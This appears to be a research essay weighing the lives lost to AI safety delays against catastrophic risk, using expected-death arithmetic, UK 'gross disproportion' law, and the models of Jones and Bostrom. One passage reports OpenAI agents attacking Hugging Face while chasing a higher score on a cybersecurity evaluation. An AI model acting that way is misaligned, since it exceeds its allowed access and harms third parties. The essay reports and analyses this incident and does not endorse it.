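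Amodei's financial interest in AI may be a result of his beliefs as well as a cause of them. He worked in biology before AI, and he gives his father's death as a reason for urgency. Someone with that history who came to believe that AI could end most disease would have a strong reason to start a company to build it, and would then own shares in that company.

But sincere people can still be biased. In an experiment that Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein described in 1997, students read the same evidence from a $100,000 lawsuit over a road accident, and the researchers paid them for accurate guesses of what a judge would award. Students playing the injured person guessed about $14,500 more on average than students playing the defendant, even though both groups had only just received their roles and had little at stake in the result. Amodei has had his role for much longer, and far more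 money depends on it. Evidence that he means what he says would therefore count against dishonesty but not against bias.

Bender suggested a test of sincerity in 2023 by asking why executives who honestly feared extinction would not "just stop". The usual reply is that less careful companies would carry on without them. That may be true, but it is also convenient for executives who want to continue. A better test is whether a company accepts a disadvantage that its rivals don't share. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. He also thinks the company's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, which is the process Amodei wants to slow.

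On the day of the listing, Amodei made a promise that sounds stronger. He said Anthropic would pace the training and release of its models, "taking as long as is necessary", and would not give in to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. If Anthropic held back a profitable model for a year while a competitor released a similar one, the promise would be hard to dismiss as marketing. A short delay would be weaker evidence, because calling a model too dangerous to release is also good publicity for it.

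Making the same medical forecasts to every audience, with the same conditions, would be a useful sign that Amodei isn't adjusting them for financial gain. He could also publish dated milestones and his probability for each, such as the chance that an AI-designed drug will halve deaths from a particular cancer by 2032. A promoter would avoid doing this, because people notice a missed milestone much more easily than the failure of a vague forecast. Directors could go further by tying part of an executive's pay to treatments that succeed in large trials.

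Anthropic's own drug projects may eventually provide the best evidence on this question, because the company will have to choose a timetable when it hires staff and budgets for trials, and an unrealistic choice will cost it money. Anthropic says one of Mithril's potential drugs could be ready for human trials in late 2028 at the earliest. If the drug then took the seven to eight years that Amodei calls typical, it would reach patients between late 2035 and late 2036, around the time when, by his forecast, most major diseases should already be curable. With the one-year trials he assumed in 2024, it could arrive in late 2029.

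## How many lives would a safety delay cost if the forecasts were right?

The claim that regulating AI costs lives depends on four others. The forecast of rapid cures has to be right. The rule has to delay AI models, and those models have to be the ones that the cures need. Finally, the delay has to reach patients. Marc Andreessen and others who have used the argument against regulation put no numbers on any of this, but the arithmetic is short:

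expected deaths from delay = yearly deaths × share preventable × delay in years × pass-through × probability that the forecast is right

Pass-through is the fraction of a delay to AI models that becomes a delay to cures. If a rule delays models by four months and that delays cures by one month, pass-through is one quarter. If the cures don't need the models that the rule covers, pass-through is zero.

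### A worked example

The values below are illustrations, and only the first is close to a measurement.

| Input | Value | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the world each year | 60 million | 60 million |
| Share that the cures would prevent | One half | 30 million a year |
| Delay to AI models | Three months | 7.5 million |
| Pass-through | One half | 3.75 million |
| Probability that the forecast is right | 10% | 375,000 |

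The answer, 375,000 lives, is an average over two outcomes. With these values, there is a 90% chance that the delay deprives nobody of a cure and a 10% chance that it leads to 3.75 million deaths. Simply multiplying the 30 million preventable deaths a year by the length of the delay gives 7.5 million, 20 times as many, because it assumes that both pass-through and the probability are 1.

Assuming the cures would prevent half of all deaths is generous. Heart and circulatory diseases cause about a third of the world's deaths and cancer about a sixth, so to reach half, the cures would have to end all deaths from these diseases, in poor countries as well as rich ones.

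A one-year delay would lead to the same number of deaths whether the cures arrive all at once or gradually. Suppose they would prevent 3 million deaths in their first year, 6 million in the second, and so on up to 30 million in the tenth. If everything happens a year later, 3 million more people die in each of those ten years. That adds up to 30 million deaths, the same as from a one-year delay to a sudden cure that would prevent 30 million deaths a year.

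A cure only postpones death, and a count of deaths doesn't measure by how long. A child saved from malaria may gain 60 years, and a woman of 88 saved from cancer may gain three. If the average gain were ten years, the 375,000 deaths would amount to 3.75 million lost years of life.

The formula also leaves out the benefits of AI in the 90% of cases where the forecast is wrong. AI might still help medicine modestly in those cases, as Vas Narasimhan of Novartis expects. If it prevented only 2% of deaths in them, the same delay with the same pass-through would lead to another 135,000 deaths. So even someone who thinks the forecasts are wildly exaggerated can't conclude that a delay would cause no deaths.

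The example also assumes that safeguards don't stop researchers from using the models for medicine after release, and that no rival would supply the same cures on time. However, WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

### Which inputs matter most

Doubling any input doubles the answer, so the most uncertain inputs matter most. The next table shows how the answer changes when one input changes and the others stay the same.

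| Input | Low value | Expected deaths | High value | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share preventable | 10% | 75,000 | 80% | 600,000 |
| Delay | 3 days | 12,000 | 2 years | 3 million |
| Pass-through | 5% | 37,500 | 100% | 750,000 |
| Probability | 1% | 37,500 | 50% | 1.9 million |

The length of the delay has by far the widest range, but a government can largely control it by deciding what the rule requires. The probability has the next widest range, and nobody controls it. The estimate runs from about 25 deaths with every input at its low value to 48 million with every input at its high value. A person could defend almost any figure in between, so a single figure is of little use without its inputs.

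The inputs also depend on one another. Pass-through in the formula assumes that the forecast is right, which means trials must have become fast, since a century of medical progress could hardly reach patients in ten years otherwise. A sceptic may reasonably give the forecast a low probability because trials are slow, but lowering pass-through for the same reason would count that doubt twice.

### When does a delay to AI reach patients?

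Slow clinical trials would not by themselves absorb a delay to AI. Suppose an AI model finds a drug in January 2030 and trials take six years, so patients get it in January 2036. If the model arrives three months late, patients get the drug in April 2036, and they would still get it three months late if the trials were longer or shorter.

A safety delay would hold up cures unless they were going to wait at a later stage anyway. Suppose hospitals and regulators can start trials of 200 drugs a year, and AI produces 400 candidates a year. After two years, 400 candidates are waiting. If AI had started three months later, the queue would be shorter, but hospitals would still be testing 200 drugs a year. When trials are the bottleneck in this way, almost none of the delay may reach patients. Amodei warned in June that AI would "jam or overload" an unreformed system of drug approval, which implies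 that patients would lose little from a short delay unless the system changed.

Even if the queue of drug candidates is already full, delaying a newer model could make patients wait longer for better drugs, because companies will move the model's candidates to the front if they are better than those already waiting.

The same reasoning applies to research before trials. Niko McCarty thinks biologists need much better measurements of living cells before a superintelligence could use its full abilities. If laboratories need five years to collect those measurements with today's tools, a model that arrives three months late may still arrive before the data are ready. But if they need the new model to design the instruments, the delay sets them back three months.

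In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a broader reason to expect low pass-through. They argue that AI methods, applications and adoption advance at different speeds, and that large effects on society take decades. They also think strong safety-related "speed limits" already apply where mistakes have serious consequences, and give the FDA's supervision of medical devices as an example. AI Futures Project quotes the passage about the FDA in its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, delaying a model by a few months would barely affect patients, but the forecast of cures within ten years would almost certainly be wrong too.

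Pass-through is probably highest in the world Amodei describes, where AI runs the research and very good drugs spend a year in trials, because little besides the AI would hold up new cures. It would be inconsistent to accept that forecast and then use a pass-through of 5%.

The number of lives lost would also depend on what the rule restricts. In his second pacing essay, Amodei proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future models. The company could still use the model for biology from the first day, so the rule would delay medicine only by making later models arrive later. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a blog post, suggests a stricter rule. A company could use a new model internally only for safety testing until a minimum period had passed, starting at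 10 days and possibly rising to 90, so its biologists would have to wait too.

### How long are the delays?

Three months is a round number, and actual and proposed delays range from a few days to more than a decade. A delay's stated length can be a poor predictor of its effect.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would begin pretraining its next model in January instead of November, a delay of six weeks or more, so that it could first strengthen its security and alignment work. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, estimated the effect of the delay using its model of AI development. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of only two to three days later,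 though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, and the company can use what its researchers learn when pretraining begins.

Other delays grow. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. If the company continues to do this as AI automates more of AI research, each new generation of models will add another wait. Lifland's median estimate is that the 14-day rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. He estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months.

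Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same organisation's model to estimate that the 14-day rule would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day rule by 126 days. They explain that companies would lose less than the full wait with each generation because researchers could keep using the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismisses the 14-day offer as hopelessly inadequate. He assumes six more generations of Claude, which would mean a total wait of 84 days, but this total doesn't account for the research that would continue during each wait.

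Other proposed delays are much longer. In September Amodei wrote about gaining an extra year or two. In July the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

With the example's other values, each year of delay costs 1.5 million expected deaths, or about 4,100 a day.

| Delay | Effect on the arrival of AI | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
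| Anthropic's training delay, taken at face value | 6 weeks | 173,000 |
| The same delay, as Lifland models it | 2–3 days | 8,000–12,000 |
| A 14-day wait for each new model | 4 weeks (Lifland) to 37 days (Gould and Bostock) | 115,000–152,000 |
| A 60-day wait for each new model | 126 days (Gould and Bostock) | 518,000 |
| Amodei's extra year or two | 1–2 years | 1.5–3 million |
| Superintelligence in 2040 instead of 2030 | 10 years | 15 million |

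For the same decision by Anthropic, the face-value count of lives lost is at least 14 times the modelled count. Opponents of pacing who used the six-week figure would overstate the lives lost, and supporters who used it would overstate the time gained for safety.

The modelled figures are uncertain too. They all come from one organisation's model, so their rough agreement isn't independent confirmation. They also estimate when AI will automate research or office work, or become superintelligent, and none of these is quite the same as being able to do excellent biology. The difference matters most in the last row, because Amodei's powerful AI would be less capable than superintelligence as most people use the word. A world that waited until 2040 for superintelligence might therefore get many of the cures earlier.

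Outsiders can't easily check the actual delays either. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and the company alone decides when its safety work is finished. The post still argues that some delay occurred, because Anthropic had already disclosed one of "more than a month" in its securities filing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

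### Accidents cause delays too

A safety rule can also bring cures forward. If it prevents an accident that would have stopped AI development for longer than the rule does, its net delay is negative:

net delay = delay from the rule − (reduction in the chance of an accident × length of the setback)

Suppose a rule delays AI by three months but removes a 20% chance of an accident that would set it back by two years. The rule avoids an expected setback of 4.8 months, so on average AI arrives 1.8 months sooner than it would without the rule. In the example, that saves about 225,000 lives, not counting anyone the accident itself would have hurt.

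Accidents have already slowed AI a little. Altman said that OpenAI was forced to pause its own training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic also temporarily changed its pace after the incident. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these were a good first step but that the industry needed predictable pacing and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". OpenAI's pause lasted only a little over two weeks, so a three-month rule that was certain to prevent another incident of that size would still cause a net delay of about two and a half months.

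The argument therefore depends on a much worse accident, of a kind other industries have had. American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months after two crashes killed 346 people. An extra three-month safety review would have saved as much flying time as it took if it had lowered the chance of that grounding by 15 percentage points. In 1999 an 18-year-old, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The FDA halted the university's gene therapy trials, and the field lost much of its funding and confidence. The FDA did not approve a gene therapy for an inherited disease until 2017, though a large part of that 18-year wait was due to immature science rather than Gelsinger's death.

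A supporter of regulation who makes this argument needs evidence that the rule would prevent the accident, and that evidence can be as weak as the evidence for cures. The OpenAI agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation when they attacked. A rule covering only public releases would have delayed cures without stopping the attack.

### The mine roof and gross disproportion

Regulators have long had to decide when a safety measure costs too much. British law sets an unusually demanding test for this, which comes from a court case about a death in a coal mine.

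A section of underground roadway collapsed on a miner named Edwards as he walked along it. According to the Government of Barbados' *Reasonably Practicable*, his widow sued the National Coal Board, which ran the mine, and the Board argued that shoring up the roadway would have been prohibitively expensive. The Coal Mines Act of 1911 required the owner to secure the roof and sides of every such road. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017) explains that the owner could escape liability only by proving that this was not "reasonably practicable".

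In 1949 the Court of Appeal decided for the widow. Lord Justice Asquith explained that the phrase means weighing the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner has a defence only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. An owner who shows only that the sacrifice somewhat outweighs the risk has no defence.

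Ordinary cost-benefit analysis is less strict. As the economist Michael Jones-Lee and the risk researcher Terje Aven note in *ALARP—What does it really mean?* (2011), it recommends a safety improvement only if the cost is no greater than the benefit, whereas gross disproportion can require one that costs substantially more. (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable".)

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the test in British workplaces, has no fixed formula for when costs become grossly disproportionate to benefits. Its nuclear inspectors have started from rules of thumb that put the threshold at three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public and ten times for high ones. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people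 and injure 340. Eliminating that risk over the plant's 25-year life is worth about £9,300, so with a factor of ten the company might have to spend up to about £93,000.

The company also bears the burden of proof. Under section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, a defendant accused of doing too little must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. Hansard, the record of Parliament, shows that an MP asked the government to move this burden to the prosecution. The minister Harold Walker refused because such defendants would already have considered what was practicable as part of their legal duty. AI companies are in a similar position, since they know far more than any regulator about what their models contribute to biology and how long a test takes.

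### How promised cures would fare

Edwards is a useful guide to what people writing rules for frontier AI could ask, though it is a workplace case and doesn't bind them. For example, an AI company might refuse a three-month safety test on the grounds that the delay would lead to 375,000 deaths.

If the company made this argument under HSE's approach, the figure would not count, because the checklist allows only costs that the company bears and excludes those that fall on the public. The company could count the price of the test and the revenue it loses. It could not count all of the revenue that is only delayed, just as an oil company can't treat oil that stays in the ground during repairs as lost. Some of that money would be lost, though, because AI models lose value as rivals catch up.

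HSE has a practical reason for a similar limit, though excluding patients may seem callous. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* gives the example of a railway that raises its fares, which might lead some passengers to switch to cars, a more dangerous way to travel. The railway doesn't have to consider this, because it controls only one of the many things that influence how people travel and can't work out the overall effect. HSE adds that it would be "quite proper" for the government to consider it. By the same reasoning, an AI company couldn't use future cancer patients as its excuse for skipping a test, but legislators deciding whether to require the test could and should consider them.

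Once legislators count patients, they are comparing lives with lives, not lives with the cost of timber in a mine. HSE has a principle for measures that reduce one danger but create another. Its inspectors consider, for example, whether workers might fall while putting up a screen to protect pedestrians from falling objects. According to HSE, nobody should introduce such a measure if the new risk is greater than the old one when both are properly controlled. This principle is the best support in the British approach for the medical argument. A rule that killed more people by delay than it saved would be a bad rule, and nobody would need to show that the disproportion was gross.

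The threshold for rejecting the three-month test depends heavily on how much legislators favour safety. If they favour it by a factor of ten, they would reject the test only if they expected it to prevent fewer than 37,500 deaths. The threshold rises to 187,500 with a factor of two and to 375,000 with no bias.

A factor close to one seems fairer when lives are at stake either way. One defence of a high factor is that HSE makes whoever creates a risk responsible for controlling it, and AI companies create the risks of AI but did not create cancer. But this distinction means little to someone dying of cancer, and a government has duties to cancer patients as well as to people put at risk by AI. The case for making companies prove their figures is much stronger than the case for a high factor, and it doesn't depend on which factor is used.

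Speculative benefits are hard to prove to HSE's standard. HSE wants a sensitivity analysis, which tests whether the conclusion holds when the assumptions change. If an input could be wrong by a factor of three and the company has not used a cautious value, its result must clear the threshold by more than a factor of three to be compelling. For promised cures, the reasonable-looking inputs above gave answers that differed by a factor of nearly two million. No regulator should drop a safety test because of a figure in the middle of that range.

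An opponent of regulation could object that the dangers of advanced AI are as speculative as the forecast cures, and that HSE treats the two unequally. The objection has some force, because when the likelihood of a serious harm is very uncertain, HSE may assume for planning purposes that the harm will happen, but it makes no matching assumption about uncertain benefits. Yet disease is certain to kill tens of millions of people every year. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* accepts that safety has to be balanced against the benefits people would forgo. A fair regulator would demand ranges and evidence from both sides, including from anyone who claims that a rule prevents accidents.

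A regulator could still give the medical argument a fair hearing by asking the company to name the drug programmes waiting for the new model, say how far each timetable would move, and explain why an older model or a specialised tool wouldn't do. HSE counts only costs that are necessary for the safety measure and expects companies to schedule work for planned shutdowns where possible. An AI company should likewise have to show that it couldn't run the safety tests during training or let its biologists use the model under supervision while the tests continue.

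Anthropic could try this with Mithril's potential drug, which it says could be ready for human trials in late 2028 at the earliest. If holding back a model for three months would push that date to early 2029, the company could show its plans to an outside evaluator, and legislators would have one real delay to weigh. If the date wouldn't change, the pass-through for that drug would be zero.

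## How much catastrophic risk would faster cures justify?

In the worked example, a rule that delays AI models by three months leads to 375,000 expected deaths, because some patients might get cures later. The worst thing such a rule could prevent is human extinction. With 8.2 billion people alive, the rule breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by about 0.005 percentage points, or 1 in 22,000:

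break-even fall in risk = expected deaths from delay ÷ people alive

The 375,000 deaths are an average that includes a 90% chance that the forecast of rapid cures is wrong, while most estimates of the danger assume that someone has built very capable AI. Powerful AI would make both the cures and the danger possible, so a fair comparison assumes it for both. If it arrives and cures disease as fast as Amodei expects, the delay leads to 3.75 million deaths, and the rule breaks even if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 0.05 percentage points, or 1 in 2,200. Comparing 375,000 deaths with a risk estimate that assumes powerful AI makes the rule look ten times better than it is.

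Powerful AI might also arrive and be dangerous without speeding up cures. Suppose it has a 50% chance of arriving and, if it does, a 20% chance of producing the cures. The forecast still has a 10% chance of being right overall. But if powerful AI does arrive, the expected deaths from delay are 750,000, and the break-even falls to about 0.009 percentage points. People who expect powerful AI but doubt it will produce rapid cures should therefore require less risk reduction from a safety rule than people who expect both.

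Whether a rule can meet these figures depends on how dangerous powerful AI is. If powerful AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction, a rule that breaks even at 0.05 percentage points has to remove about 1/200 of that risk, but it has to remove nearly half if the chance is 0.1%. *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?* (Demsas, 2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of AI researchers put the chance at 10% or more, though critics pointed to the survey's low response rate.

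A low break-even figure doesn't show that a particular rule meets it. If a company runs three months of tests but would release the model whatever the results, patients wait longer for cures with no reduction in risk. Whether a rule reduces risk enough is a factual question, and people who agree completely about the value of a life can still disagree about it.

### What the break-even figure leaves out

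The break-even of 0.05 points counts deaths rather than years of life lost. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, while a cure might give a typical patient ten, so counting years lowers the break-even to about 0.01 points. But if the cures gave everyone centuries of healthy life, a patient who died waiting would lose as much as anyone killed in an extinction, and the break-even would return to 0.05.

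It also leaves out smaller catastrophes. An engineered pandemic that killed 1% of the world's population would kill 82 million people. A rule that only made that pandemic less likely would have to lower its chance by about 4.6 percentage points, a far larger reduction than would be needed for extinction. However, a rule that lowers the chance of extinction may also prevent smaller disasters, and the lives saved would count in its favour. A count of deaths would not include a permanent loss of human control if people survived it.

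The largest omission is everyone who would be born later. About 130 million babies are born each year, so counting just the next century of births at that rate would cut the break-even by more than half. Some philosophers count every person who might ever live. *Astronomical Waste*, an essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, estimated that a civilisation spread across space could support more than 10²³ lives. If those lives count fully, almost any reduction in extinction risk would justify almost any delay.

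*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes this, arguing that nobody can predict a policy's effects over billions of years. It adds that an AI that destroyed humanity, unlike an asteroid, might build a civilisation of its own. This second argument would do little to reassure anyone who values human survival for its own sake or doubts that the AI would be conscious.

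The essay's practical conclusions are less extreme than its title suggests. Its author would accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point. Both answers fit the break-even calculation. With powerful AI on both sides of the comparison and the worked example's other assumptions, a one-year delay has to lower the risk by about 0.18 points to be justified, and a ten-year delay by about 1.8. The essay overstates the deaths in a decade as nearly a billion, when 60 million a year comes to 600 million, but correcting this doesn't change either conclusion.

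So the author opposes slowing AI mainly because of two factual beliefs: that AI is very unlikely to cause extinction, and that delay would do little to prevent it. The author argues that planes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely and fixed what went wrong. That is a good argument for learning from small accidents, but it doesn't apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from it.

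### Jones on growth, longer lives and extinction

The break-even figure treats cures as the only benefit of AI. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) also considers wealth. He imagines an AI that makes people 10% richer every year, about five times the usual American growth rate, but carries a fixed chance of ending humanity in each year of use. Society has to decide how long to run it.

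The answer depends on how much people value another year of life. Jones puts this at about $250,000 for an American, roughly six times what an average American consumes in a year. He shows that society should run the AI until

value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = g ÷ δ

where g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, the right-hand side is 10. The left-hand side starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, because more money matters less to them and staying alive matters more. If the yearly risk is 2%, the right-hand side is only 5, so society should never start.

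How quickly the left-hand side rises depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer, which Jones measures with γ (gamma). When γ is 1, doubling people's consumption adds the same amount to their well-being however rich they already are. They have to become 55 times richer before the ratio reaches 10, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling, and the average American is already six-sevenths of the way to it. The ratio then reaches 10 after a 57% rise in consumption, which takes four and a half years and carries a 4% chance of extinction. Jones says he made up the yearly risks for illustration, so neither result is a recommendation.

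In his second model, which includes medicine, society takes a single gamble in which AI either kills everyone at once or permanently improves life. Without AI, consumption grows 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption grows 10% a year, and the death rate may also halve, which raises life expectancy to 200 years. The table shows the largest extinction risk worth accepting.

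| γ | Faster growth only | Unlimited consumption, same death rate | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, longer lives justify far more risk than even unlimited wealth. Nearly all of the 29% comes from medicine, since halving the death rate in Jones's formula while leaving growth at 2% gives about 26%. Jones explains that longer life and extinction are "in the same units". The ceiling on well-being limits the value of extra money but not of extra years of life.

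Jones's 29% comes from comparing using AI now with never using it, assuming that without AI the death rate stays at 1% forever. It therefore doesn't prove that cures justify an enormous gamble over accepting a safety rule, which could let people use AI a little later. Applying his equations to a one-year wait, with γ at 2 and the lower death rate, shows that the wait is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points. Jones also notes that it may be best to delay AI while safety work can still reduce the danger.

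Houlden (2024) extended the model in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* so that a pause could improve safety. More than a year later, Houlden reported that a coding error had affected the table of recommended pauses, and that the corrected code gives a recommended pause in some of the cases.

In Jones's model, people who care more about future generations accept less risk if AI brings only wealth, but far more if it also halves the death rate. In the second case, with γ at 2 and unlimited consumption, putting much more weight on the future raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. This happens because the lower death rate lasts for ever, so future generations live longer too and the population grows faster. The result again depends on medicine never making the same progress without AI. If ordinary research would get there in two centuries, someone who cares about the next million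 years would lose very little by waiting.

Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse. Someone who agrees with them would tolerate less risk than the table shows, even if they accepted all of his facts.

### Bostrom on people now alive

Bostrom reached an even more startling figure in 2026, after leaving out the future generations that his earlier work had emphasised. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, people would live about 1,400 more years on average instead of 40. Launching it would therefore raise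 life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. This is true for any x below 97%.

The 97% figure assumes an end to ageing, which is much more than most of the forecast cures would achieve. Bostrom also considers a gain of only 20 years. His formula gives widely varying results for other medical achievements.

| What AI achieves | Average years left | Life expectancy rises if the risk is below |
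|---|---|---|
| Ends all deaths from cancer | 43 | 7% |
| Adds 20 years | 60 | 33% |
| Doubles the lifespan to 150, as Amodei forecasts | About 115 | 65% |
| Ends ageing | 1,400 | 97% |

These percentages, like Jones's, apply only to a choice between launching AI now and never launching it. Bostrom also considers waiting, which gives researchers time to make AI safer but means some people die before it arrives. As long as the risk is fairly small, waiting stops being worthwhile roughly when another year would lower the risk by less than a person's chance of dying in that year. The best delay is then usually less than ten years. An early launch makes sense both when safety work goes very fast, because a short wait is enough, and when it goes very slowly, because waiting achieves little. In Bostrom's model, never launching is best only when the risk is extremely high and hardly falls.

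Bostrom's model probably overstates how many people would die during a short delay. He gives everyone a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, so that people have 40 years left on average. In a population of 8.2 billion, that means 205 million deaths a year, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to only 62 million a year. Most people with decades left to live are unlikely to die this year, so a one-year delay would lead to less than a third as many deaths as his model implies.

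In a more detailed version of the model, Bostrom assumes that researchers learn fastest once they can study the dangerous system itself. The best plan is then often to develop the system quickly and pause for months or a few years before releasing it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also finds that safety tests are worth having if the decision-maker is willing to act on the results. A supporter of pre-release approval could agree with all of this. Amodei's call to slow development fits the model less well, because in many of Bostrom's cases reaching the dangerous system sooner would be better.

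Bostrom doesn't turn these results into a policy, partly because real pauses can go wrong. If a pause comes too early, people may refuse another when they need it. AI development might also move to less careful countries, or hardware might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly and dangerously when it ends.

He also argues that people would have less reason to rush superintelligence if specialised AI or ordinary research produced good treatments for ageing first, because more of them would live long enough to benefit from it later. In his example, a 90% fall in age-related decline would let people wait 50 years at less risk to their lives than a ten-year wait carries today.

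### Whose lives, and whose decision?

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who had also criticised Anthropic's 14-day wait, objects in *Full speed ahead!* mainly that Bostrom ignores future generations and most of what living people want besides their own long and pleasant lives. He thinks most ordinary people, if asked, would refuse to accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. He doesn't cite a survey, but he is right that you can't tell what people would choose from a formula for life expectancy.

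Bostrom answered a similar complaint in the comments under the online version of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*. He wrote that he would not argue that considering only existing people is correct, but that it might be part of a better view and was worth studying separately. That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but Häggström worries that powerful people will remember the paper's surgery analogy without this qualification.

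*A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, but that people who care only about their own survival should accept more. An executive who hopes to live for centuries might therefore estimate the odds correctly and still take a gamble that would be bad for everyone else.

Häggström also objects that nobody has asked the rest of the world for its consent. A patient who agrees to risky surgery risks one life, but a company that launches superintelligence risks everyone's, including those of people who would have refused. He admits that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority. A majority can make a decision legitimate, but it can't consent on behalf of the minority, whether it votes to launch or to wait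 while some people are dying.

### Two people who accept the benefits and still favour caution

In *The Costs of Caution* (2023), the journalist Kelsey Piper responded to a complaint on Twitter that people with terminal illnesses couldn't wait for a moratorium on AI to end. She accepted nearly everything the complaint assumed. About 150,000 people die every day, and five million families a year lose a child under five. With AI that could do a scientist's whole job, the world might go from tens of thousands of top medical researchers to hundreds of millions. Piper argued that anyone who expected a cure for cancer by 2200 should see a good chance of getting one within years of such AI.

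She also had a personal reason to want faster AI. Her grandparents were in their nineties, and she thought it might be their best chance of living more than a few more years. She still wanted AI to slow down, because the risk of a catastrophe humanity could never recover from seemed too high. She said this judgement assumed little progress on safety, and that most of her hope came from the possibility that people would slow down and make that progress.

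Piper and someone who wants to speed up can therefore agree on the benefits and on whose lives count, but they disagree about how large the risk is and how much extra time would reduce it. Better evidence of safety should change her mind, but a larger promise of cures might not, because she has already granted that the benefits would be enormous. By June 2026 she had become sceptical about cures for cancer in particular. According to Demsas, who debated her, Piper argued that language models are good at tasks whose results someone can verify, and that much of the work of curing cancer is not like that.

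Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has more to lose from a delay. She carries a mutation that gives her a high risk of several cancers. Her mother has the same mutation and was diagnosed with breast cancer at 45. Pierson was 35 and had just had her ovaries removed when The Atlantic published her article *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* in June 2026. Dario Amodei had mentored her when she was a student at Stanford, and they had both dreamed of using AI to detect cancer.

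Pierson's disagreement with him is partly about facts. She doubts that AI will cure cancer soon enough to help her, because cancer data are limited, trials are slow and nobody can experiment freely on patients. She also thinks scientists have not yet made full use of the AI they have. If she is right, she would be giving up only a small chance of an early cure, which is a smaller sacrifice than her headline suggests.

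The rest of her argument would hold even with a better forecast. She writes that she would welcome ever more powerful AI if curing cancer were its only effect. But she worries that society isn't ready for the other effects, which include lost jobs, inequality, surveillance and warfare, according to AI Brief's *AI professor argues cancer promise does not justify rushing frontier AI* (2026). None of these has to kill anyone, so the break-even calculation leaves out most of what she fears. Someone who counted only deaths could agree with all her predictions and still reject her conclusion.

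Even if Marc Andreessen was wrong to equate blocking AI with murder, his accusation raises a problem for Pierson. She can accept a higher risk of cancer for herself, but a policy that slowed AI would impose her choice on other women with her mutation, some of whom would rather accept the risks of AI.

### Are the old and sick wronged by delay?

The break-even figure is an average, and it varies widely between people. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 0.02% chance of dying in the next three months, while a 90-year-old has a chance of around 4%. Suppose that AI would save both of them as soon as it arrived, and that they cared only about their own survival. The 20-year-old should then accept a three-month delay if it lowered the risk of extinction by at least 0.02 percentage points. The 90-year-old should want a reduction about 200 times as large. Someone with two months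 to live might reject any delay.

Many people think that society should give extra weight to those who are worst off, and Bostrom argues that doing so favours an earlier launch of AI. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from a gamble on AI, and the old and sick have less time to wait for better odds. One reply is that a 70-year-old has already had a full life, and that dying at 20 is a much greater misfortune. Bostrom thinks people who say this confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that now often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life in exchange for excellent health.

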